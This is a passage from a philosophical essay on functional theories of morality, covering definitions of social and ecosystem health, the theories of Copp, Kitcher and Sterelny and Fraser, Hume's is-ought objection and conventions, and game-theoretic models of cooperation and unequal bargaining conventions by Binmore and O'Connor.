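On Sidgwick's reading of Stephen, health is whatever tends towards survival. This definition is simple, but it is plainly wrong in medicine because, as Dale Jamieson (1995) points out in *Ecosystem Health*, people can live long, unhealthy lives or short, healthy ones.

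Health can also mean statistical normality. Durkheim judges a society's practices by whether they are typical. The philosopher Christopher Boorse developed a subtler version for medicine, in which an organism is healthy if its parts contribute to survival and reproduction about as well as is typical for its species, age and sex. On a similar account, a society would be healthy if its courts, farms and schools worked about as well as those of comparable societies. James Nelson (1995), in *Health and Disease as 'Thick' Concepts in Ecosystemic Contexts*, describes a case that is awkward for any account based on what is normal for a species. Some salmon decay and die, apparently in pain, after they spawn. This is normal for them and may help them reproduce, but nobody would call a decaying salmon healthy.

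A society is healthy in the sense of self-maintenance if its members' own activity keeps it going. This sense resembles the organisational account of function, and Stephen comes close to it when he describes a society as capable of maintaining itself. Finally, a society is healthy in the sense of resilience if it can recover from a shock. Bryan Norton (1995) describes this ability in *Objectivity, Intrinsicality and Sustainability* when he says that ecosystems often heal themselves after a disturbance, though only up to a limit.

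The same society can be healthy under one of these definitions and unhealthy under another. For example, the people of an imaginary island have lived on a single crop for three hundred years. The climate is steady and no neighbour threatens them. They would starve if a blight came, but nobody has any reason to expect one. They repair their own terraces, train their own farmers and settle their own quarrels. Similar islands nearby grow several crops and get 50% more food from the same amount of land.

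| Definition of health | Is the island healthy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes | Nothing that anyone can foresee threatens it |
| Statistical normality | No | Its farms produce less than those of similar islands |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | The islanders' own work keeps it going |
| Resilience | No | It could not recover from a blight |

Small changes to the story show further differences between the definitions. If mainland officials took over the terraces and the courts and were certain to stay, the island would survive as before but would no longer maintain itself. If the neighbouring islands switched to one crop and their harvests fell, the island would become normal even though its people lived as before.

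Now suppose someone proposes a rule requiring each family to plant a tenth of its land with a second crop that nobody likes. The islanders probably ought to adopt the rule if health means resilience, but they don't need to if it means survival. They can't choose between these definitions just by appealing to the word "health". They have to decide how much comfort to give up for protection against an unlikely disaster, which is the sort of question a standard of right is supposed to answer.

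None of these definitions directly measures how well a society treats its members. The caste society has survived for centuries and maintains itself, and if it restored the landowners to their estates after a famine, it would count as resilient too. The sacrifice society also survives and maintains itself, as long as officials keep sending people down the mines. The happy society does neither, because it is using up its soil and water. This last verdict supports health as a standard, since its people's contentment hides how badly things are going. But a utilitarian who counts their descendants' suffering can reach the same verdict.

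It is also unclear when a society has recovered and when another has replaced it. If the caste society abolished caste, a reformer would say it had been cured, while a landowner might say it had died. Stephen admits that there is no precise test of whether a social tissue has remained the same.

### Does "health" describe or evaluate?

Some ecologists and policy analysts wanted to make "ecosystem health" a scientific goal for environmental policy, an idea others linked to Aldo Leopold's land ethic. Jamieson, Nelson and Norton disagreed about whether calling something healthy reports a fact about it or expresses approval, and the same question arises for societies.

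Jamieson thinks the language of health makes people's preferences look like facts, because whether someone is healthy seems to be a question for science in a way that how they feel does not. Yet even human health is less objective than it looks, since German doctors treat low blood pressure that American doctors regard as a good sign. The language is also easy to abuse. Racists describe the people they hate as diseased, and the Soviet Union sent dissenters to psychiatric hospitals. A politician who calls a society sick can make a disagreement about values look like a problem for experts to solve.

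Nelson replies that a word can describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and "brutal" and "courageous" are standard examples. If Jack giggles when he hears that his colleague Paula has an ulcer, we think he is callous or doesn't understand what illness is, because calling someone ill already gives others a reason for concern. But illness can't be purely a matter of what people dislike. People once classed slaves' desire to escape as a disease, "drapetomania", and they were mistaken. If illness were only what we mind, we could also cure cancer by hypnotising everyone into not minding it. The salmon example shows that illness isn't purely a matter of biological design either.

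But a thick word doesn't always have moral significance. A mechanic may call a carburettor sick without anyone being obliged to feel sorry for it. Nelson thinks that illness in an ecosystem matters morally in the way Paula's does only if the ecosystem has value apart from what people want from it. Norton disagrees. If the carburettor is in a Red Cross ambulance full of wounded children, repairing it is an urgent duty to the children. Similarly, he says, we can have duties to protect an ecosystem because people depend on it, now and in the future.

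A society seems more like the ambulance than like Paula. Jamieson observes that an ecosystem can't mind being ill, and that a claim about America's health is really a claim about how healthy its people are. A society contains people who mind what happens to them, but it doesn't follow that the society itself minds. If we should care about its health for the sake of its members, then the preference view and utilitarianism can explain why, and the functional account is no longer distinctive. Its defender could say that a society has a good of its own. Jamieson warns that this idea has appealed to fascists as well as to Hegel, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute it.

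A more attractive option is to build the members' good into the definition of a healthy society. The caste society and the sacrifice society would then be unhealthy however long they lasted. But to apply this definition, we would already need to know which ways of treating people are good, which is what The Spectator complained about. Thick concepts can still be useful. Learning that a soldier is brave, for example, tells us something important about him. But a thick concept of health can't supply a wholly non-moral fact from which the rest of morality follows. If we take the evaluation out, we get something like the four definitions above, and it is an open question whether a society that is healthy in that sense is a good one.

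### Civilisation as an organism

Yaneer Bar-Yam (2016), in *Ethical values*, applies the idea of social health to all of humanity, treating civilisation as a single organism in which different social groups are tissues. Liver cells and muscle cells behave differently, and the body needs both. Bar-Yam infers that two groups can have conflicting values and both be right, because each set of values contributes to the health of civilisation. Stephen's moral law, by contrast, binds people as members of society and not because of their special place in it. Bar-Yam isn't a thorough relativist, though. He thinks only a few of the many possible value systems are valid, and that even intolerance can be justified in its proper context.

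The difficulty is telling which value systems are valid. Bar-Yam says that it is hard to see how an individual's values affect the health of the whole, and that it is a mistake to judge one value system by another. This worsens the measurement problem that Sidgwick raised. Stephen could at least compare societies that had survived with others that had not, but there is only one human civilisation.

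Bar-Yam proposes two universal principles. The first is that, with few exceptions, members of one group should not harm or disrupt others, whether physically, mentally, emotionally or in their relationships. The second is that people may sacrifice themselves for the common good, as soldiers and parents do, but may not impose a sacrifice on anyone else. The main exception to the first principle is enforcement by police and courts, which do for a society what the immune system does for a body and can likewise do too little or too much.

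These principles are appealing, and the ban on imposed sacrifice condemns the officials in the sacrifice society. But it is hard to see how the ban follows from the health of the organism. Bar-Yam prohibits harm because it disrupts the functioning of the whole, but the sacrifice society would fall apart if the harm stopped. Healthy bodies also kill huge numbers of their own cells. If it is wrong to treat people that way, it must be because people differ from cells, and the most obvious difference is that people mind being killed.

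## What societies need as the ground of moral truth

Three contemporary theories keep the idea that morality depends on what works for people who live together, but drop the comparison between a society and a body. David Copp starts from what societies need, Philip Kitcher from the lack of concern for others that makes group life hard, and Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser from the conditions for stable cooperation. Each theory includes a truth condition for moral claims, an account of what would make a claim such as "lying is wrong" true.

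### Copp's society-centred theory

Copp distinguishes moral standards from moral propositions. "Do not steal" expresses a standard, which people can obey or ignore but can't believe, and which is neither true nor false. "Stealing is wrong" expresses a proposition, which people can believe and which may be true. Copp proposes that the proposition is true if and only if the standard has the right kind of authority. He treats etiquette the same way. Wearing a hat indoors is impolite if the rule against it has the authority that matters in etiquette, perhaps because the rule is one of the local conventions that make social life pleasant.

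What gives a moral standard its authority is its connection with a society's needs. In the later version of his theory, the truth condition is roughly this:

Something is wrong relative to a society if and only if it is contrary to the moral code that, if the society shared it, would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values.

Copp leaves out a society's moral values, because counting them would mean using its existing moral opinions to help justify those same opinions. He also thinks that societies generally have no non-moral values, so moral truth depends almost entirely on their needs.

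Suppose the families of a farming village keep their grain in separate barns. If their code let people take grain from any barn, nobody would have much reason to grow a surplus. If it only prohibited taking grain, a family whose crop failed would starve or leave, and the village would be short of workers at the next harvest. The village might do best under a code that prohibits taking grain but requires families with a surplus to lend some of it. In that case, stealing grain and refusing to lend any of a surplus are both wrong there, even if everyone in the village despises borrowers. A code that required people to love every neighbour as much as their own children might work better still, but Copp considers only codes that human beings could become motivated to follow.

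Copp thinks all societies have the same needs. Each needs its members to get along, to cope with the problems they share, and to cooperate well enough to meet their own needs and live flourishing lives. Needs differ from wishes, so a society doesn't need to conquer its neighbours just because its people long to. His most important claim is that a society can meet its own needs only by enabling its members to meet theirs. This at least partly answers Sidgwick's complaint that a miserable society might last as long as a happy one, because a society whose members can't meet their needs is failing to meet its own, however long it lasts.

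The same claim brings Copp close to Braybrooke, who also judges rules by whether they enable people to meet basic human needs. Braybrooke attributes to the natural law tradition the claims that some moral rules apply to everyone, that people and their societies thrive only if those rules prevail, and that people are mostly inclined to follow them. Copp points out that utilitarians, Kantians and people who deny that there are robust moral facts could all accept these claims. The position is distinctive because it includes the Functionalist Thesis, that facts about thriving make moral propositions true. Copp is less sure that any rules are universal. He thinks that societies in different circumstances may do best under different codes, and that only evidence can settle how much those codes would have in common.

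In the original 1995 version of Copp's theory, the justified code was the one that a society would be rational to choose. Braybrooke suspected that this put society in the place of Aquinas's God, as a lawgiver whose choice makes things right. Copp answers that the choice is only hypothetical, and that it would be rational because the code serves the society's needs. He now prefers to leave choice out, partly because a standard of rational choice would need its own justification, and so on without end. But the theory can then no longer rely on whatever authority rationality has, so it needs another explanation of why anyone should care about the justified code.

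### When a society's needs seem wicked

Copp can deal with many cases in which a society seems to need something terrible. A dictator may need secret police to stay in power, but the dictator isn't the society. The caste society's code keeps the society going, but Copp asks which code would work best. If the farmers would be healthier and more productive owning their own land, the caste code isn't justified. This standard is better than survival, although it makes the wrongness of caste depend on a prediction about farming and politics.

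The sacrifice society is harder, because by stipulation it falls apart without the metal. The answer depends on whether a society that enables "its members" to meet their needs must do so for every member or only for most. If it must do so for every member, this society can't meet its needs under any code, and Copp's theory can only rank the ways in which it fails. If most members are enough, the best code may well permit officials to force people into the mines, and the theory would then imply that forcing them is not wrong there. A code that relied on well-rewarded volunteers would be better if it worked, but the problem remains if nobody volunteers.

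Copp could add that wrongness is always relative to a society, much as weight is relative to a gravitational field. An act can be wrong relative to one society's justified code and not another's. So an outsider whose own society's code condemns forced labour in deadly mines can truly say that the officials are acting wrongly relative to that code. This is little help to the miner, who wants to know whether the officials are wronging him, because the answer depends on which society's code we have in mind.

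### Kitcher's ethical project

Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) argues that ethics is a social technology whose original function is to remedy altruism failures, which are failures to respond to someone else's desires. Our ancestors could live together because they cared somewhat about one another's desires, but they found it difficult because they didn't care enough. Chimpanzees have the same trouble and repair the damage afterwards, sometimes by huddling and grooming for up to six hours a day. Humans found a less time-consuming method, which was to agree on rules that prevent quarrels. Kitcher thinks they were doing this at least 50,000 years ago. In his view, ethics has taken on further functions as societies have changed.

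Philosophers usually explain moral progress as the discovery of moral truths. Kitcher defines truth in terms of progress instead. A change in a society's ethics is progressive if it makes ethics perform its functions better, and then:

"X is wrong" is true if and only if a rule against X would enter ethical codes through progressive changes and would remain in them through an indefinite series of further progressive changes.

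His main example is honesty. Kitcher (2012) argues in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* that people need information from one another to get what they want, so refusing to tell the truth is typically an altruism failure. A rule of honesty remedies a whole class of such failures. On his account, it is true that lying is bad because no progressive change would remove this rule as long as people live together and depend on what others tell them. Kitcher calls this a vague generalisation, and the vagueness makes his case much easier to make. It is easy to believe that some rule in favour of honesty would survive, but harder to say whether that rule would let a doctor lie to a frightened patient.

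Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that we can be confident that any moral rule will survive. They imagine that cheap fusion power ends all scarcity, so that altruism failures no longer matter and the rules against them serve no purpose. They also imagine scarcity so extreme that two people have only enough food for one, and a rule of equal sharing would kill both. We expect physics to converge on a stable set of theories because the laws of nature stay the same, but the conditions of social life keep changing.

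Kitcher replies that he is assuming certain permanent conditions, such as people's need for one another, and that if we ever escaped them the ethical project would end. Self-sufficient angels would have no ethics. He admits that some familiar maxims may fail his test. His appeal to permanent conditions answers the case of abundance better than the case of scarcity, since two starving people still have to decide what to do. But Kitcher could build the condition into the rule, leaving a duty to share when there is enough for everyone. Most moral rules have exceptions of this kind and can still be true.

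### Did ethics begin with altruism failures?

Critics also dispute Kitcher's history. Braddock and Rosenberg argue that our ancestors needed norms long before the date he gives, in order to develop language, look after one another's children and preserve inventions. They suggest that it took over a million years to get from the hand axe to an axe with a handle because people had no settled way to reward those who came up with good ideas and taught them. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, in *Deus Ex Machina*, add that conventions can emerge from repeated interaction without anyone discussing rules. They think the original function of ethics was probably something broader, such as social coordination.

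Kitcher concedes that coordination came early and that 50,000 years is only a minimum. But he replies that the models his critics admire explain how people came to behave nicely, not how they came to reflect on their behaviour and make rules for it. That seems right. He also says that altruism failures were part of all the other problems, since people who ignored each other's wishes couldn't work together on anything. This is less convincing, because it stretches the term "altruism failure" a long way. O'Connor and colleagues note that he even counts failing to develop one's own talents as one.

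The dispute matters because Kitcher wants to use the original function of ethics to guide ethics today, though Smyth would question whether we can learn much about the present function from an ancient one. The caste society is extremely well coordinated, so it succeeds if ethics is for coordination. But if ethics is for making people respond to one another's desires, the landowners are probably failing.

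### Equality only as far as cooperation requires it

Michael Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, accepts Kitcher's account of the function of ethics but argues that it can't support his account of truth. Early rules, he says, didn't have to remedy every altruism failure, only those that got in the way of cooperation. If moral truth depends on that function, then women are the equals of men only to the extent that treating them worse would interfere with cooperation, and relieving pain is good only to the extent that ignoring it would. People already ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain and cooperate as well as ever. Kitcher had argued that domestication brought animals into something like a society with us, and that inflicting pain makes people's own lives worse. Smith finds this credible as ordinary moral reasoning, but thinks Kitcher's definition of truth doesn't entitle him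 to it.

Smith also describes how a belief could help cooperation and still be false by Kitcher's standard. In Smith's example, men have more power than women and want to keep it, but must give something up to get women's cooperation. If everyone comes to believe that women are fully equal, women may press less hard, because they expect men to make the remaining changes willingly. Men can then concede less. Smith thinks this is a fairly accurate description of what has happened.

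Kitcher had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who asked whether the function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures or to avoid the social harm they cause. Kitcher compares social conflict to the pain of a disease. The disease is our limited responsiveness to one another, and it causes trouble in so many ways that people have to treat the disease itself. In a Palaeolithic band, he says, this required attending to the wishes of every member, because the members all needed one another.

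That may well be true of the band. But a modern majority can often do without the cooperation of a small, powerless minority, and farm animals can't withhold theirs. If ignoring them causes no conflict, their case is like an infection without symptoms, and Kitcher has to explain why we should treat it. If he says that being ignored is bad for them, then the reason to help them is their suffering, not the function of ethics.

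Smith suggests that Kitcher keep his explanation of how ethics arose and give up his account of truth. One alternative is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and are not, strictly, beliefs about moral facts. On this view, someone who says that women are the equals of men is endorsing a norm of equal treatment, whether or not cooperation requires it. Kitcher objects that non-cognitivists can't explain what makes later attitudes better than earlier ones. Smith replies that calling the later attitudes better is itself a moral judgement, which non-cognitivists can make by endorsing those attitudes. This reply doesn't provide an independent test of progress, but if Smith's main objection is sound, Kitcher's own test gives the wrong results.

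### What if the functions of ethics conflict?

O'Connor and colleagues like the idea that progress means improving on what we have, and think it works well when ethics has a single function. But Kitcher says that ethics has several functions, and they can conflict. Equal shares serve the original function of making people responsive to one another, while some inequality may give a community more resources, so a change can be progress by one measure and decline by the other.

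Kitcher chooses between them by adopting what he calls a normative stance, which gives priority to the original function. He defends it partly by arguing that it is coherent and continues the ethical project people have long pursued. His critics reply that these features can identify a stance without justifying it. Plenty of harsh and simple codes are coherent. Continuity may be unavoidable, since nobody can rebuild ethics from nothing, but that doesn't make it a virtue. We think the abolition of slavery was progress because of what slavery did to people, and we would think so even if abolition had made our ethics less coherent.

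Kitcher replies that coherence only helps people who already have an ethical code decide between two ways of continuing it. It doesn't justify a code from scratch. He also says that a philosopher can only propose how to weigh the functions, and that the community must decide after an inclusive discussion. This is modest and sensible, but it moves him away from the strong form of the functional account, which holds that a standard can bind people who all reject it. Kitcher says instead that ethical truth has no source outside the decisions of the community pursuing the project. So when functions conflict, what is right depends at least partly on what people would agree to.

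### Sterelny and Fraser on cruelty

Sterelny and Fraser claim less than Copp or Kitcher because their truth condition covers only the part of moral thinking that tracks facts about cooperation. Within that part, "X is wrong" is true if one of their near-optimal packages of norms includes a maxim against X.

They give the example of "Do not be cruel", which probably belongs to most such packages. They believe that people came to accept it partly because it is true, and suggest several ways this could happen. People notice how their actions make others feel, and feel better or worse themselves as a result. In a mixed society, they can see whether neighbours with different norms have friends who help them or are stuck in feuds. Groups whose norms support cooperation also tend to do better than others. Norms can spread for worse reasons too, as when powerful people promote the ones that suit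 them.

If the maxim is true because of facts about cooperation, it could have been false. Sterelny and Fraser accept this. They conjecture that if human beings could cooperate only by supporting cruel punishments, we would respond differently to cruelty. They also admit that a norm permitting people to enjoy others' pain might belong to an optimal package of norms if it encouraged people to punish bullies and free riders. Perhaps it is sometimes appropriate to enjoy the suffering of those who deserve it. But cruelty seems bad mainly because of what it does to the victim, and that is the same whether or not other people's enjoyment makes punishment easier to organise.

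Sharing the gains raises a similar difficulty. Sterelny and Fraser say that a good package distributes them appropriately and is therefore stable. The caste society distributes them very unequally and has been stable for centuries. If "appropriate" just means lasting, the landowners' share is appropriate. If it means fair, Sterelny and Fraser need an account of fairness that doesn't come from stability. They could argue that a more equal society would produce larger gains, which is often plausible, but that argument would give them no grounds to condemn a highly productive caste system.

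### The is-ought objection

All three theories face an objection that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He complained that writers on morality go from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Against the functional account, the argument runs as follows:

1. That a rule serves a function is a fact about what happens, or would happen, when people follow it.
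2. It doesn't follow from such facts alone that anyone ought to follow the rule. We need a further premise, for example that people ought to do whatever serves that function.
3. Facts about functions can't establish the further premise.
4. Therefore, the fact that a rule serves a function doesn't show that anyone ought to follow it.

Defenders of the functional account can accept the second step and still resist the conclusion. As Sterelny and Fraser point out, chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though people can understand the word "water" without knowing this. We might likewise discover that wrongness is the property of violating the rules that best serve a society, which would supply the missing premise.

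But chemists had good evidence that water is H₂O, because the structure of H₂O explains how water behaves. To make an equally good case about wrongness, a philosopher has to explain its most important feature, which is that an act's wrongness seems to be a reason not to do it. So the objection remains, as a question about what gives wrongness its authority over what we do.

In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp holds that any adequate theory must explain why "honesty is good" bears directly on our decisions in a way that "honesty is rare" does not. It isn't enough that moral properties motivate people, since sweetness does too and isn't a moral property. Moral belief also doesn't always motivate. Copp imagines Alice, who believes that God commands us to support the death penalty but is too compassionate to want to, and who campaigns against it while believing that she is doing wrong.

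Copp holds that moral claims are about the standing of standards, and that a moral standard has authority because it belongs to a code that enables people to live together and thrive. He thinks nothing more is needed, though he concedes that putting it this way is dogmatic. Whether it is rational to be moral is, for him, a separate question about how moral standards relate to rational ones. He sees no more reason to make morality's authority depend on the answer than to make rationality's authority depend on whether moral people would be rational.

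This explains why moral claims are "ought" claims of some kind. But a gang has needs too, and some code would best serve those needs. Copp can say that a gang's code isn't a morality, because moralities belong to societies. That may be correct about the word "morality", but it doesn't show why a member of a society should give its code more weight than a gangster gives the gang's. The miner in the sacrifice society could agree that the justified code requires him to go down the mine and still ask why he should go. Someone who profits from breaking the rules could ask the same question, though with less excuse. So Copp answers the objection if "ought" means "ought according to the justified moral code", but not if it means what a person has most reason to do. On his theory, morality binds people who reject it in roughly the way etiquette binds rude people, although much more depends on morality.

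Smith looks for the missing authority in the nature of agents instead. He starts from the idea that an agent's function is to realise its desires. An ideal agent would therefore want to protect its ability to understand the world and act in it, now and in the future. Smith argues that it couldn't consistently limit this concern to itself, so it would want to help all agents and avoid interfering with them. If our reasons depend on what ideal versions of ourselves would want, everyone has reason to help others and not interfere with them, regardless of what cooperation requires. The least secure step is from an agent's own future to other agents, since it could coherently care about its future and not about them. Even if the argument works, it favours a rival to the functional account, because what we ought to do would depend on what agents are and not on what societies need.

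People grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and ethical commitments, and Kitcher thinks the useful question is how they should revise it when they learn something new. He rejects the usual version of Hume's question, which asks how to deduce a morality from bare facts, because nobody starts that way. He compares this revision to chemists giving up phlogiston theory for Lavoisier's chemistry over about two decades, for good reasons that nobody can reduce to a formula. Similarly, someone who learns how ethics began in small groups might come to see global conflicts as the same problem on a larger scale.

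This is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof from bare facts. But a slaveholder also starts with a mixture of beliefs and commitments, and he could revise them gradually without ever freeing his slaves. Kitcher can say that the slaveholder is ignoring the original function of ethics, but the slaveholder wants to know whether that function should guide him. O'Connor and colleagues are right that its age doesn't answer that question. They would make the ordinary moral argument that slavery is cruel, and accept that nothing in the history of ethics will convince someone whose values are different enough.

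Sterelny and Fraser don't claim to answer the objection. They think being moral is in most people's interests most of the time, and that evolution has therefore given us a commitment to moral rules that we don't reconsider in each case. They say that if moral authority is anything, it is this commitment. This commitment helps explain why people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, but not why they ought to.

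Their theory also separates moral truth from the reasons people actually have. A norm's truth depends on how well things would go if people adopted it, but what it is sensible for one person to do often depends on the norms other people already follow. Suppose local custom forbids men and women to talk to each other. The custom reduces cooperation, so the norm behind it is false on their view. Yet anyone who ignores it will alarm the neighbours and lose their trust, which is a reason to obey. Someone who follows a better norm that nobody else accepts may get no benefit from it and do no good.

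## Balance as an equilibrium among agents

Following a norm often makes sense only because other people follow it. A functionalist might conclude that a society works well when its members' ways of behaving fit together. Samuel Alexander, in *Moral Order and Progress* (1889), describes the moral order in this way, as an equilibrium of persons in which everyone's claims get full recognition. In his view, conduct is good only because it fits into this order. A man who drinks moderately has balanced his desire for drink against what he owes his family and other people, and his act has no extra quality of goodness for a special moral sense to detect. Alexander admired Stephen's book but regarded social health as just one form of equilibrium.

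People usually assume that only one course of conduct is right in given circumstances, so Alexander needs there to be only one possible equilibrium. He thinks two people could not settle equally well with A two degrees above B or with A one degree below B, because B would never have accepted the worse arrangement. In a fair trial of strength, he says, a compromise measures how strong each side really is.

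If so, the moral order reflects strength. The landowners in the caste society are much stronger than the farmers, so a compromise based on strength would leave the farmers with very little. It is hard to see why that would count as full recognition of their claims. Game theorists later showed that Alexander was also wrong to think there can be only one equilibrium.

### Hume on convention

Hume had already described how such an order could arise without anyone designing it. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he starts by observing that people are mostly generous only to their family and friends, and that possessions are scarce and easy to take. I notice that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone if you leave mine alone, and you notice the same. Hume calls this shared sense of interest a convention. It isn't a promise, because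 promises depend on conventions. Two men rowing a boat, for example, pull together although neither has promised the other anything. Rules of property develop gradually, as languages do, while people learn from experience how inconvenient it is to break them.

Hume sees that a single just act can do harm. If a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", the public is worse off, and honesty can ruin the person who practises it. The benefit comes from the whole scheme of stable property, which works only if people apply its rules generally. Hume's argument, like Copp's, therefore supports codes rather than individual acts.

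Hume adds that every individual gains from the scheme, since society would dissolve without it. But this is a low standard, because the farmers in the caste society may also be better off than they would be living alone in the wild. Hume thinks people establish the rules of justice out of self-interest, but consider justice a virtue because they sympathise with the public interest, even when an injustice happens too far away to affect them. On his account, a convention can therefore be stable without deserving approval.

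The rowers also have an easier problem than property owners do. Neither rower gains by stopping while the other rows, but a thief may gain a lot by stealing while everyone else is honest. Hume answers elsewhere in the *Treatise* that people who expect to need each other again will return favours because they foresee what would happen if they refused.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

The game theorist Ken Binmore turned this answer into a general theory in *Natural Justice* (2005). According to *Review of "Natural Justice" by Ken Binmore* (2024), he uses "social contract" to mean the common understandings that help a society's members coordinate. He thinks a good social contract is stable, efficient and fair, and he complains that most political philosophers ignore stability and efficiency.

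In *The Origins of Fair Play*, a lecture that summarises the book, Binmore (2007) explains why stability comes first. Police officers and judges are members of society with their own interests, so nobody stands outside society to enforce a contract that its members would gain by breaking. A lasting social contract must therefore be an equilibrium of what he calls the game of life, which people play with one another repeatedly. Efficiency rules out equilibria that allow a Pareto improvement, and fairness chooses among those that remain. Like Stephen, Binmore compares society to an organism, and he says that moral codes keep a healthy society's parts working smoothly together.

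In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is the bad one, in which both players defect. Binmore thinks scholars have made too much of this, because a species whose interactions all took that form would never have become social. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben play the dollar game repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. Let T be the $5 a player gets by exploiting a cooperator, R the $3 each gets if both cooperate, and P the $1 each gets if both defect. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the players are impatient or unlikely to meet again.

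Each player follows the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. If Ann keeps cooperating, she gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

She does at least as well by cooperating if R/(1 − δ) is no less than T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

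δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the minimum δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. So cooperation is an equilibrium if a dollar in the next round is worth at least fifty cents now. If δ is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth $30 to Ann and defecting only $14. Waiting to defect later doesn't help her, because she faces the same choice with the same future payoffs in every round. A bigger temptation requires more patience. If exploiting a cooperator paid $21, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

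The players also have to notice when someone defects, and they must not know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, both will defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, The Game of Life*, finds three workable ways to treat games with a known end, with different consequences for Binmore's account of morality.

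Real punishments are usually milder than the grim strategy. Diamond traders in Antwerp permanently exclude a suspected cheat, but Binmore thinks most people punish one another without noticing, by greeting someone less warmly or turning a shoulder slightly away. Hunter-gatherers first laugh at an offender, then refuse to speak to him, and expel him only if he persists.

### The folk theorem

Several game theorists independently proved a much more general result in the early 1950s, now known as the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game as long as each player gets, on average, more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the dollar game it is $1, because the worst Ben can do to Ann is to defect, and she can then get $1 by defecting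 too.

Suppose Ann always cooperates, while Ben cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Ann gets $1.50 a round on average and Ben gets $4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither gains by departing, since Ann prefers $1.50 a round to the $1 she would get if both defected. The pattern is also efficient, because no other pattern would raise Ann's average without lowering Ben's. So it passes Binmore's tests of stability and efficiency, although Ben is plainly taking advantage of Ann.

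Another equilibrium gives Ann the $4 and Ben the $1.50, and there are infinitely many others, including permanent mutual defection. Alexander's argument fails because a compromise can reflect what people have come to expect rather than how strong they are. Ann and Ben have the same options and payoffs, so Ben isn't stronger. Ann accepts the arrangement that favors Ben only because resisting it alone would make her worse off.

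The minimax payoff doesn't protect the weak much, because it depends on what others can do to you if they try. Officials who can kill a miner can keep his payoff close to nothing. An equilibrium also may not last. If no family in the happy society would gain by using less soil and water while the others carried on as before, that society is in equilibrium, but it will still collapse within three generations. A society can therefore be balanced in the game theorist's sense without being just or healthy.

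### How unequal conventions arise

Societies might still tend to settle on fair equilibria. Cailin O'Connor surveys the evidence from computer and mathematical models in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022). Most of these models use the Nash demand game, in which two people each demand part of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the bargain fails, and in the simplest version both get nothing.

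Suppose a green person and a yellow person divide 10 units, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. Each cell below gives the green person's payoff first.

| | Yellow demands 4 | Yellow demands 5 | Yellow demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Green demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Green demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria here are the three pairs of demands that add up to 10. We can now ignore the colours and imagine one large group whose members meet at random and copy whoever does well. At first, 20% demand 4, 50% demand 5 and 30% demand 6. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 5 average 3.5, because they get nothing when they meet someone who demands 6, and those who demand 6 average 1.2. Demanding 6 therefore dies out, and once it is rare, demanding 5 yields more than demanding 4, so eventually everyone demands 5.

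The group can also get stuck with two thirds of its members demanding 4 and one third demanding 6. Everyone then averages 4, because many bargains fail or leave part of the resource unclaimed. Equal division, the fair outcome, avoids this waste, and O'Connor explains that this is why a single group in these models is most likely to end up there.

Colours change this because once people can see who is green and who is yellow, they can learn to demand different amounts from their own group and the other. Greens can always demand 6 from yellows, and yellows can always demand 4 from greens. As O'Connor points out in LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, groups with such a convention waste nothing. The convention is also as stable as equal shares, and for the same reason: a yellow who asks for 5 gets nothing, and a green who asks for 5 gets one unit less. The colours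 have nothing to do with need, effort or skill, and nobody has stolen from or threatened anyone, yet yellows get a third less than greens for as long as the convention lasts.

How often unequal conventions arise depends on the model. O'Connor reports that in an early model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, two groups reached equal shares most often but also consistently reached both of the unequal conventions. Her own work finds a high probability of unequal conventions under many reasonable conditions. In her 2025 lecture *Dynamics of Inequity*, she argues that inequity is the likelier outcome of cultural evolution. These frequencies depend on where a population starts and how its members learn, so they aren't estimates for real societies. But producing inequality requires only visible categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning.

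Differences in power make inequality more likely. If one group loses little when a bargain fails, its members have little reason to learn to make low demands. O'Connor finds that a few powerful members can give their whole group an advantage, so a powerful woman can lose out because women on average have less power. According to a review of her book *The Origins of Unfairness*, she suggests that this is why societies that depended on ploughs or big-game hunting developed greater inequality between men and women.

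Group size can matter too. A member of a small minority meets people from the majority much more often than a member of the majority meets people from the minority, so the minority learns faster how to deal with the other group. Early on, when demands still vary widely, the safest demand is 4. The minority may learn to make it first, and the majority then learns to demand 6. O'Connor says she and two colleagues have found experimental support for this effect.

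These models probably understate how unjust the world is. As O'Connor acknowledges, they describe people who bargain freely, and colonial powers that enslaved and killed people weren't bargaining with them. The simpler models are still a problem for the functional account, because they show that the parts of a society can fit together perfectly in an arrangement that favours one group for no good reason.

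### Which conventions survive mistakes?

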